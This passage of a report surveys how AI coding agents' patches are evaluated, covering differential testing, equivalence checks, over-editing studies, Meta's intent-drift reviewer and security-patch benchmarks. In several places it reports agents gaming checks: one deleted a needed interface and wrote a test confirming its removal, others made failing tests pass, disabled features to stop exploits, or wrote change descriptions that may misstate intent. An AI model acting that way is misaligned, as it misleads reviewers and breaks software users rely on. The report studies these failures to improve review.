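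The reference patch is sometimes wrong, although all these comparisons assume it is right. Another sympy issue concerned a function that writes Python tuples (fixed lists of values) as source code. A tuple with one element needs a trailing comma, as in "(1,)", because "(1)" is the number 1. The developers' patch adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty one comes out as "(,)", which is not valid Python. The agent's patch adds the comma only when there is exactly one element, so it writes the empty tuple correctly. Wang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate how two patches can diverge.

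*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites research on major operating systems in which between 14.8% and 24.4% of developers' fixes made after release were incorrect.

More often, the reference is one of several reasonable choices. Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file, because each figure held a link to its on-screen canvas, which Python could not save. CodeStory's patch removes the link before saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded again, while the developers' patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue required only that saving work, so Wang and colleagues put CodeStory's patch among the 51 whose correctness they could not decide.

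A test based on the reference patch can require a choice that is peculiar to that patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests did this in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they revised or removed those tests before reporting their results.

Tests that developers write can have the same fault. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and later audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five software engineers per task identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

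Some tests were too strict and enforced implementation details that the task description never specified. Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. In both cases, a working patch can fail merely because it differs from the developers' patch. Other tasks had tests that covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers picked weak test coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. In a fourth group of tasks, the description pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

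OpenAI traces much of this to where the tasks come from. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, not to define every acceptable solution. Reviewers should therefore investigate a failed test or a difference from the reference before rejecting the patch. Wu and colleagues describe an older study of Java repairs in which tests generated from the developers' fixes flagged 16 patches that people had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the patches were incorrect and the other six were false alarms.

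The comparison still helps the reviewer. Someone who knows the software can answer "should a figure get its canvas back when someone loads it?" more easily than "is this patch correct?"

### When the old program is the only one to compare with

Outside experiments there is normally no reference patch, because a project that already had a correct fix would not need the repair. The usual substitute is the unpatched program. It works best for refactoring, which is meant to restructure code without changing what it does. In that case W is empty, so every difference in behaviour is drift.

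Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to measure how often models change a program's behaviour by accident. They asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the original if they could not change it safely. A fuzzer, a tool that generates many varied inputs, then produced 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each program. The inputs stayed within limits that people had checked by hand, so that no program failed on input it was never meant to handle. A single different output counted as a change in behaviour.

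Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed behaviour. Of the 933 that did, 202 (just over a fifth) passed all the existing tests, which is almost 6% of all 3,538 refactorings analysed. One of the three sets of programs had about 21 tests per program and the others had three to eight, but the larger test suites missed changes just as often. The best-performing model, GPT-4o, is now well out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The programs were also short exercises, and the models did worse on the longer ones.

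Later work on larger projects shows that the risk depends on what the agent is trying to do. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent told only to "improve maintainability" mostly made low-risk edits. Renaming variables alone made up 41% to 57% of its refactoring operations. When the agent received specific measurements of the code's problems, it restructured more and broke behaviour more often.

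*RepoClean* (2026) had seven models remove obsolete code from real projects. All seven broke test files that had previously passed. This happened in 115 runs, and in 72 of them the model also made a failing test file pass. One agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. That test passed, and only an older test exposed the mistake.

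A comparison also covers only what it records. Dristi and Dwyer compared outputs. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a wider definition of behaviour that includes errors, changes to stored data that other programs can see, and timing. A tester who compares only what the customer-export function returns, and not the file it writes, will not notice the missing customers.

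### Sorting wanted from unwanted differences

A repair is supposed to change some behaviour. If a tester compares the agent's Point2D patch with the unpatched program, two differences appear. Sympy now accepts (1, 2) with evaluation off, and it also accepts (i, 1). The first change is requested in the issue, but nothing in the issue justifies the second. Comparison with the old program is enough to expose the drift here, as long as someone checks which differences were intended.

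*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) automates this sorting with a tool called Testora. A language model writes tests for the code that a pull request changes, and Testora runs them on the old and new versions. The model then answers five questions about each difference. Is it noteworthy? Could it be due to chance? Does the test use only the project's public functions? Are the test's inputs legal? Does the difference match what the developer intended, judging by the pull request's title, description and discussion? Testora reports a difference only if all five answers point to a real, unintended change.

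In one case, developers of the scientific library scipy extended an entropy function to accept more kinds of array, and its result for the same 14 numbers changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description gave no reason for a different result, and the developers merged the change without noticing the difference. Testora found 19 regressions of this kind in four Python projects. It also found 11 changes that accidentally fixed a bug.

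Sorting differences into intended and unintended is much less reliable than the comparison itself. Pradel labelled 164 differences, of which 25 were unintended. Testora's default model found 60% of those 25, and 58% of its alarms were correct, so it caught about 15, missed about 10 and raised about 11 false alarms.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a newer tool that makes these differences easier to find. It traces the calls to each changed function back to a public function that a test can use, and tells the model which changed lines its tests have not yet reached. The tool exposed differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. On the 439 that came from Testora's data, it found differences in 350, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. Generating five times as many tests with Testora raised its total only to 277, so guiding tests to the changed code helped far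 more than adding tests did.

In 70 pull requests, only the new tool found a difference. Hu and colleagues ran Testora's classifier on a sample of the tests for these pull requests. It flagged seven of the 70 as regressions, and five of those were real. The researchers did not check the other 63 by hand, so the number of regressions the classifier missed is unknown.

At Meta, engineers decide whether a detected change in behaviour is a fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects risky code changes and generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. In its more successful form, a model lists ways the change could go wrong, writes a faulty version of the program for each, and writes tests that would catch those faults. Automated checks remove many of the false alarms. Over about six weeks in 2025,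 the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. The engineers said dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes.

None of these three studies examines agent-written patches separately. Testora infers the intent of a change from the pull request description, but an agent often writes that description itself and may present an accidental change as deliberate. For agents' patches, the original issue or request is a safer guide to intent.

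A comparison with the old program also can't show whether a repair is finished, because an agent that changes nothing would pass. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), which has agents move whole projects to a different set of technologies, first checks that the agent did the migration rather than keeping or copying the old code. Later, six other agents each get an hour to write tests that expose differences between the original and the migrated program.

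### Proving that two versions agree

Testing can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions agree on every input. No procedure can decide this for all programs, and a demand for complete agreement would reject every bug fix. Charalambous and colleagues therefore aim for conditional equivalence. They choose a property φ that marks the behaviour worth keeping and require, for every input s,

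P(s) satisfies φ ⇒ P(s) = P′(s),

where P is the old program and P′ the new one. The patched program must match the old one wherever the old result was acceptable, and is free to differ elsewhere. If W is the set of inputs on which the old program violates φ, the condition means that D lies entirely inside W. This is stricter than the "more-correct" rule of Diallo and colleagues, which lets one acceptable result replace another. The patch that sorts the customer list by name satisfies their rule but fails this one.

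The comparison can be limited to the results that other code uses. In one example, a function should trim 2 from both the width and the height of a box, but the old version trims only the width. A patch corrects this. Another function calls this one and reads only the width. Comparing whole boxes would flag the fix as a difference, even though the width the caller reads is the same.

The tool has a language model propose a contract for the old function. In this case, the contract requires the new width to equal the old width minus 2 and doesn't restrict the height. A verifier (a program that constructs proofs) checks that the old function always obeys the contract, then checks the patched function against it. A bad guess by the model can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier rejects any contract that the old function breaks.

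Charalambous and colleagues tested the underlying check on a benchmark of 272 pairs of C programs. It never certified differing programs as equivalent, and it exposed nine pairs wrongly labelled as equivalent in the benchmark. Writing the contracts was harder, with the three models they tried producing usable contracts for between 36 and 40 of 51 C programs that averaged about 20 lines each.

The guarantee is also limited to runs that finish, so a patch that makes a function loop forever can go undetected. In the current tool, φ covers only safety faults such as memory errors and division by zero, so the tool treats a wrong but safe result as behaviour to preserve. The method suits small C functions whose fault is a crash or a memory error, and is far from able to handle an agent's rewrite of several files.

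### Stating a property instead

A property-based test checks many generated inputs for a property that should hold for every input. It doesn't need a second version of the program, so it can be used inside W, where the old program produces no correct outputs.

In the customer export example, comparing the old and patched functions on records without names shows that the patched function omits records that crashed the old one, but not whether omitting them is acceptable. If the export is a backup, it must contain as many records as the database, and checking that property shows that the omission is unacceptable.

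Some properties apply to almost any program, such as never crashing or misusing memory. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a tool that checks for these properties, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches in one set. However, when researchers built Opad into the repair tool SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug than before.

Properties specific to one issue are harder to get right. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a tool that generates a property-based test from an issue and uses it to check an agent's patch. On patches for 396 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches and 19 of 151 correct ones. This raised the share of correct patches from 38% to 49%. Many wrong patches passed because the tests check only for the behaviour reported in the issue, so they can't detect damage elsewhere in the program.

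In 15 of the 19 wrongful rejections, the issue was clear enough but the generated test was wrong. Someone who knows the software should therefore read the property before relying on it. A property as short as "the export contains every customer" takes much less effort to read than the patch.

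## Finding changes that nobody asked for

A property such as "the export contains every customer" protects one behaviour that somebody thought to specify. After a patch passes its tests and any property checks, a reviewer still has to read it and decide whether it does more than was requested.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often maintainers accept passing patches after this reading. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it.

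The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of issues scores 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark's before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

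Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own. Others fixed the issue but broke other code, which is behaviour drift. A third group worked but had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Poor quality can make later repairs harder, but users of the program would not notice it.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved patch quality. METR's overall finding that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches therefore does not measure how many patches damage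 behaviour.

METR cautions that the maintainers could not run tests, the issues were old, and a reviewer might have recognised a patch the project had already merged. Each agent also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap does not describe current agents.

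### Why the length of a patch is a poor guide

A long patch is a warning that an agent may have gone beyond the request, and some benchmarks now check automatically whether it has. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote its tasks and marking criteria. The criteria can limit which files and how many lines a patch changes, and a language model can check that the edits stay in the right place, such as inside one function. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

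In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. Those scores are now out of date and the leaderboard uses a new version of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Like METR's rejection rate, the scores reflect both behaviour and style. In one task, Opus 4.8 failed an essential criterion for sending only the first line of a long warning through a new logging function and printing the rest directly, even though the user would have seen the same text either way.

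Limits on size and location can stop a sprawling patch, but they would not stop the sympy patch that disabled a validity check by adding one line. They can also count against useful work, such as added tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference came from tests. On program code alone, the median model changed fewer lines than the developers (0.86 times as many).

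A reviewer may welcome extra tests, but should check that they test something. FrontierCode runs an agent's new tests on the unrepaired program, where they ought to fail. Agents seldom run this check themselves. In Goel and colleagues' sample, only 8.7% of the patches with test changes came from runs in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it.

Extra program code is the bigger concern. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) used overlapping categories to sort 530 passing repairs that had changed far more than necessary. In 64%, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it had reworked the solution instead of patching the fault. About 35% changed the code's outputs or side effects. These were extreme cases, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary patches, but they show why a reviewer needs to know what each part of a patch does.

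### Taking a patch apart

Goel and colleagues developed a method for this called Delta Residue Attribution. It has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and note which step last wrote each line. Then split the finished patch into blocks, each a run of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Undo one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task's tests. If they fail, the block is needed. If they still pass, it is unneeded as far as the tests can show. Repeat for every block.
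3. Probe the program code that seems unneeded. A language model reads the issue and the block, then writes short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. Run these scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' fix. Goel and colleagues modelled this step on PatchDiff.
4. Label the step in which the agent wrote each block as debugging, fixing, revising or cleaning up.

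The share of blocks that the tests need is the patch's necessity precision, NP:

NP = (1/N) × Σ n(u),

where N is the number of blocks, and n(u) is 1 if the tests fail without block u and 0 if they pass.

Suppose the company with the crashing customer export uses the exported file as a backup. It asks an agent to stop the crash on empty names and strengthens the twentieth test to check that the customer with no name appears in the file. The agent's patch has five blocks.

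| Block | What it does | Tests without it | Behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes an empty field when the name is empty | fail | nameless customers go missing |
| 2 | Defines a helper function that block 1 calls | fail | nameless customers go missing |
| 3 | Treats a name made up of spaces as empty | pass | customers with such names go missing |
| 4 | Catches any error in a record and moves on to the next | pass | a damaged record stops the export |
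| 5 | Repeats a check that an earlier line already makes | pass | no change |

The tests need two of the five blocks, so NP = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4.

Of the other three blocks, block 3 completes the repair, because names made up of spaces also crashed the old program. Block 5 is unnecessary but harmless. Block 4 is dangerous because it lets a backup finish without the records it could not process, which nobody asked for. The probes can reveal these differences between the blocks, which the tests cannot detect. If the developers' own fix also handles names made up of spaces and still stops at a damaged record, its behaviour on those inputs matches the patch with block 3 but without block 4.

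Goel and colleagues use this comparison as a stronger standard. A block also counts as needed if, on the probes, it changes behaviour and the developers' fix behaves like the patch with the block in place. In the example, block 3 now counts, so NP rises to 3/5, or 0.6.

Undoing one block at a time can mislead when two blocks guard against the same crash. Suppose the twentieth test had still checked only that the export finishes without an error. It would pass without block 1, because block 4 would catch the crash, and it would pass without block 4, because block 1 would prevent the crash. All five blocks would look unneeded and NP would be 0, although removing blocks 1 and 4 together would bring the crash back.

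### What the unneeded code does

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful agent runs with 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were not needed to pass the tests. That average includes many patches with only one code block, which is needed by definition because removing it would leave no patch. In patches with two or more code blocks, about a quarter were unneeded. On DeepSWE, the figure for an average patch was about 20%.

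The probes covered 3,559 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks from SWE-bench Verified, and 89% of these changed the program's behaviour. A typical block raised or suppressed an error on inputs close to those in the issue. The percentage depends on which model writes the probes. On a sample of 388 blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol's probes detected a change in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 81%.

The comparison with the developers' fix divides the probed blocks as follows.

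| Result of the probes | Share of unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| The developers' fix behaves like the patch with the block | 35.5% |
| The developers' fix behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| The developers' fix matches neither version, or the results are mixed | 8.4% |
| The block makes no difference | 11.5% |

Over a third of the blocks that the tests did not need therefore did something the developers had also done. The 44.6% are the clearest cases of drift, about one block for every four patches. When Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into a sample of the patches, the agents' own tests caught 73% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code.

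Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. Only 4% came from debugging, so requiring agents to delete their debugging leftovers would remove very little. Stopping earlier would not help much either. Goel and colleagues took about 3,000 patches that agents had kept editing after their own tests first passed, and reverted them to that point. The number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269.

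A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it will leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, so a high score is no reason to review a patch less carefully.

### Whether agents do this more than people

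Developers also write code that the tests do not need. When Goel and colleagues graded the developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified in the same way, the result depended on what counted as a needed block.

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents' NP | Developers' NP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in the way the developers' fix does | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
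| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

With the tests as the only measure of which code was needed, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, and only three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers left about the same amount.

The stronger standard reverses the result because it reclassifies 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35.5% of the agents'. Part of this gap follows from the definition. To grade a developer's block, the probes compare the developers' fix with itself, so every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, which is why the developers' score is 0.970 in both the second and third rows. To count as needed, an agent's block has to change behaviour in the way the developers chose.

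The −4.5 points therefore measure how far agents depart from the developers' choices in code that the tests do not cover. Because this standard cannot detect developers' unrequested changes, it cannot show whether agents make more of them than people do. The third row uses the same standard for both groups, but that standard counts harmful drift as needed code, so it only measures how much of the code does nothing. No one has yet settled the question with human judgements. Goel and colleagues planned to have people label a sample of blocks as required or excessive, but have not done so.

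### Removing the extra code

Someone who wants a shorter patch could ask for one at the start. *When Models Edit Too Much* reports that instructions to preserve the existing code consistently reduced excess edits in experiments on small repairs. But Goel and colleagues cite research in which such instructions barely helped when agents worked on whole projects.

The alternative is to clean up the patch after it is generated. *Refine After Generation* (2026) treats this as a separate step. The shorter patch must still meet the intended specification, but in practice there are usually only tests to check it against.

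Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up patches without the benchmark's hidden tests. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a close relative, was given the issue and the finished patch and had to justify each part or drop it. In test-based pruning, a program removed each code block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. They measured precision (the share of removed blocks that were unneeded) and recall (the share of unneeded blocks that were removed), using the stronger standard.

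| Method | Patches covered | Precision | Recall | Patches still passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning removed 863 blocks, and more than half of them were needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests exercised. Similarly, GenProg disabled POST requests in nullhttpd because the tests didn't exercise them.

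The 89.1% figure also overstates how safe pruning is. The method never removes a patch's last code block, so it could not change the 1,468 patches that had only one. The roughly 270 patches that stopped working must all be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed.

Removing only the blocks that both methods selected kept 98.3% of patches working, but eliminated just 27% of the unneeded code. None of these options is reliable enough to edit a patch without supervision. The list of blocks that the tests do not need is more useful for deciding what to read first. A reviewer can run the program with and without each block and judge whether the request justifies the difference.

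### Comparing a change with the intent behind it

When there is no developer's fix to compare with, a record of the conversation in which somebody asked an agent for the change can help separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a review system that Meta has built. It uses such records and scores how far a change has drifted from its author's intent.

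One language model reads the conversation, the change's title and description, and any linked documents, and lists what the developer wanted to achieve. It does not see the code, because it could then infer the intent from what the agent did. Another model reads the code change without the conversation or description, and lists what the change does. Maddila and colleagues call this backtranslation. A third prompt has a model compare the two lists and give a score from 0 (fully aligned) to 100. Scores above 75 are for changes that meet none of the intentions or do severe damage, such as deleting functionality.

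The score combines two kinds of drift. An agent may fail to follow instructions, for example by solving the wrong problem, or it may make changes that nobody requested. Unrequested changes raise the score only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so adding a useful safety check does not raise it.

This means a model has to judge which additions are harmful. In the customer-export example, backtranslation might describe the original repair as "skips customers with no name". A model could detect the conflict if the developer had told the agent that the file was a backup, but would have little evidence of one if the conversation mentioned only the crash. As with Testora, the agent may also have written the description of the change.

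To check the first step, researchers wrote down the intentions behind 121 agent-written changes. About 88% of the intentions the model listed matched theirs, and the model found about 88% of the intentions they had written down. A language model also decided which intentions matched.

For the drift score, people placed 118 changes in five categories, from perfect alignment to major drift. ARCTIC chose the same category for 64.4% of them, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of about 10 points. Most errors were small, so agreement was high (0.907, where 1 is perfect) on a measure that penalises large errors most heavily. The system did well on changes that were fully aligned or badly wrong, but it correctly identified only 7 of the 20 with moderate drift and 9 of the 25 with significant drift. A patch that does its job but also makes a harmful extra change belongs in one of these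 middle categories.

Meta uses the score to help decide which changes can skip review by a colleague before merging. If drift is low and a companion tool flags no risky code, the author can vouch for the change and merge it. But the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a change is safe. On 208 changes with a known problem, the tool's top five findings included the location of a real defect only about 10% of the time.

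Early results from use are mixed. Between two versions of a change, authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more than authors who did not. But they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may already have been more careful. Meta has attributed no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system. They do not report how many changes the percentages cover, so the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support dropping review by a colleague.

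The drift score also relies on models reading text, without running the code. A model could easily approve the agent's sympy patch, because a summary saying that the patch skips the coordinate check when evaluation is off sounds like the change requested in the issue.

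## Closing security holes without disabling the feature

While an ordinary bug report usually describes something a program should do, a security report describes something it should stop doing, such as crashing on a malformed image or writing files outside the folder the user chose. The report often includes a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the vulnerability. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, notes that a security repair tool often has only this input to work from instead of a set of tests.

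A patch can make a proof-of-concept exploit harmless by correcting the code that mishandles its input, or by refusing every input of that kind. If a malformed image crashes a viewer, a patch that refuses all images in that format stops the attack, but users can no longer open any of them. GenProg's patch for nullhttpd disabled POST requests in the same way. Refusing the input is also the easier edit, because the crash report shows the line where the program failed, and raising an error just before that line is enough to stop the crash.

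Security patches can therefore fail in two opposite ways. An incomplete fix lets some harmful inputs through (W minus D, in the notation used earlier). A patch that breaks a feature refuses or mishandles legitimate inputs that used to work (D minus W). Blocking more inputs makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. A crude patch can fail both ways at once, for example by blocking a word that appears in only some attacks and in harmless text.

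### The range() function in PHP

In the programming language PHP, range() builds a list of the values between two endpoints, so range(1, 4) gives the numbers 1 to 4 and range('a', 'd') gives the letters a to d. The function must decide whether to treat its endpoints as numbers or text. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, by Le, Shi and Xing, describes a fault in how range() makes this decision, which PHP's developers track as GH-13094.

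PHP gives each type of value an internal number. If either endpoint's number was at least as high as a string's, range() added the two numbers. If the total was less than twice the string's number, range() used its code for numeric ranges. Otherwise it treated both endpoints as strings. But two different types could add up to the same total as two strings. In Le, Shi and Xing's proof of concept, range(9.9, []), the endpoints are a decimal and an empty array, and PHP crashed when it read a non-string value as a string.

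The developers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check for mixed types. A second, more defensive patch keeps the sum and, just before PHP reads the strings, adds a check that raises an error if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's existing tests.

However, PHP's range() is meant to accept a number together with a string that contains a number. The call range(9.9, '0') should convert the '0' and count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of 1. It does so with the developers' patch but raises an error with the defensive patch. The developers added a test for this call along with their fix, and only that test distinguishes the two patches. The defensive patch would look like good practice to a reviewer because it checks its inputs before using them. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to know that range() is meant to accept mixed endpoints.

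### What four checks can detect

Le, Shi and Xing applied four oracles to every patch in their study.

| Oracle | What a pass means | Defensive range() patch |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The program still compiles | pass |
| PoC | The known attack input caused no crash in ten runs | pass |
| Regression suite | The tests that existed before the fix still pass | pass |
| Developer's test | The tests that the developers added with their own fix also pass | fail |

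Building the patched program doesn't test its behaviour. Rerunning the proof-of-concept (PoC) input exposes an incomplete fix only if that exact input still does harm. It can't expose a lost feature, because a program that rejects every input also passes. The regression suite can expose a lost feature, but only if somebody had already written a test for it. The developer's test checks inputs close to the fault, so it can expose either an incomplete fix or a lost feature.

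The study used 112 past vulnerabilities and similar bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The same coding agent tried to fix each one with three Claude models in turn. It had a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC or the developer's test.

| Model | Pass the PoC | Pass the regression suite | Pass the developer's test | PoC passes that fail the developer's test |
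|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

With Opus 4.7, the agent stopped the PoC for 101 of the 112 bugs and passed the developer's test for 68 of them. The other 33, or 32.7% of the apparent successes, failed that test. That share was about 44% for the oldest model, and almost all of the improvement came with Opus 4.7. Pass rates on the regression suite differed little between models, falling slightly while the pass rate on the developer's test rose by 17 percentage points.

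Not all of the 33 failures are lost features. A patch can fail the developer's test because it leaves a similar attack open, rejects a legitimate input, or makes a reasonable choice that differs from the developers'. Le, Shi and Xing do not count these cases separately, and they accept that some of the tests may be too narrow. Some of the 68 patches that passed may also be wrong, because passing the test does not prove that a patch is correct. Anthropic has released newer models since the study.

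Le, Shi and Xing also tested the effect of showing the agent the PoC. For the 62 bugs in Go, the PoC is a short program that shows which function fails and how. When the agent running Sonnet 4.0 had it, the number of patches that stopped the attack rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. For the 25 bugs in C and C++, the PoC is mostly an unreadable data file, and supplying it changed neither number. These are single runs, so the rise of four could be chance. Anyone with two attack inputs for the same vulnerability should withhold one until the agent has finished, as with held-out tests.

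### Expert review of patches that passed

People who know the software can judge whether a patch that passes these checks is right. One set of these judgements comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of these vulnerabilities.

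*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, gave the final's 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler agents for comparison. One was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The other, MultiRetrieval, does little more than search the code and write a patch. Both received the attack input and the crash report. Automated checks rebuilt each patched program, replayed the attack and ran the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

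Some fixes were incomplete. In the PDF library pdfbox, patches tightened an XML parser's settings but missed a critical setting. In mongoose, a networking library, the crash reports did not name the combined source file that the compiler used, so the agents patched the files named in the reports and left the combined one vulnerable.

Other patches damaged a feature. One patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels. A patch for Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, turned relative links into absolute ones when it only had to check that they did not lead outside the target folder. If someone later moved the unpacked folder, its links would still point to the old location.

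A common error in patching endless loops was to add a fixed limit on repetitions. This stops the program from hanging, but it leaves the faulty loop in place and may cut short the processing of a legitimate file that needs more repetitions. Zhang, Park and colleagues do not count each kind of error, but they name ten vulnerabilities for which patches changed the program's behaviour in ways the functional tests did not cover.

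The best competition systems appear to have done better. The organisers counted 37 patches from Atlantis, the winning system, of which six (about 16%) were wrong, and 24 from Buttercup, which came second, of which five (about 21%) were wrong. However, these counts are small, and the percentages are shares of all the patches the systems chose to submit, whereas the 38% and 46% are shares of patches that had already passed automated checks. The systems also patched different sets of vulnerabilities. Several of the researchers belonged to the team that built Atlantis.

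According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, the more accurate systems used at least one of three extra checks before submitting a patch: they replayed several attack inputs instead of one, ran a fuzzer on the patched program, or used a language model to criticise the patch. One system, Artiphishell, fuzzed its patches for five minutes, and all 11 it submitted were correct, though it may have faced easier vulnerabilities. Two other finalists had only 32% and 23% of their patches accepted, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two projects. Nobody has tested the systems with one check removed at a time, so we don't know how much each check contributed.

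Extra attack inputs and fuzzing both test whether any input still crashes the program, so they mainly catch incomplete fixes. A patch that disables the vulnerable feature would pass both. Of the three checks, only the model's criticism could reveal that a feature was gone.

### Root causes and symptoms

Many of the wrong patches in the competition study changed the code where the program crashed instead of the code where the fault arose. Researchers distinguish a root-cause fix, which corrects the fault, from a symptom fix, which prevents the crash but leaves the fault in place.

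Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how often patches that pass strong automated checks fix only the symptom. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex and their own agent, Kumushi, both using GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Kumushi first generates variants of the crashing input and records which functions they run. It then gives the model the 20 functions most likely to be involved. The checks required a patch to stop the original crash, pass the project's tests and block every other crash that a fuzzer had found in 12 hours.

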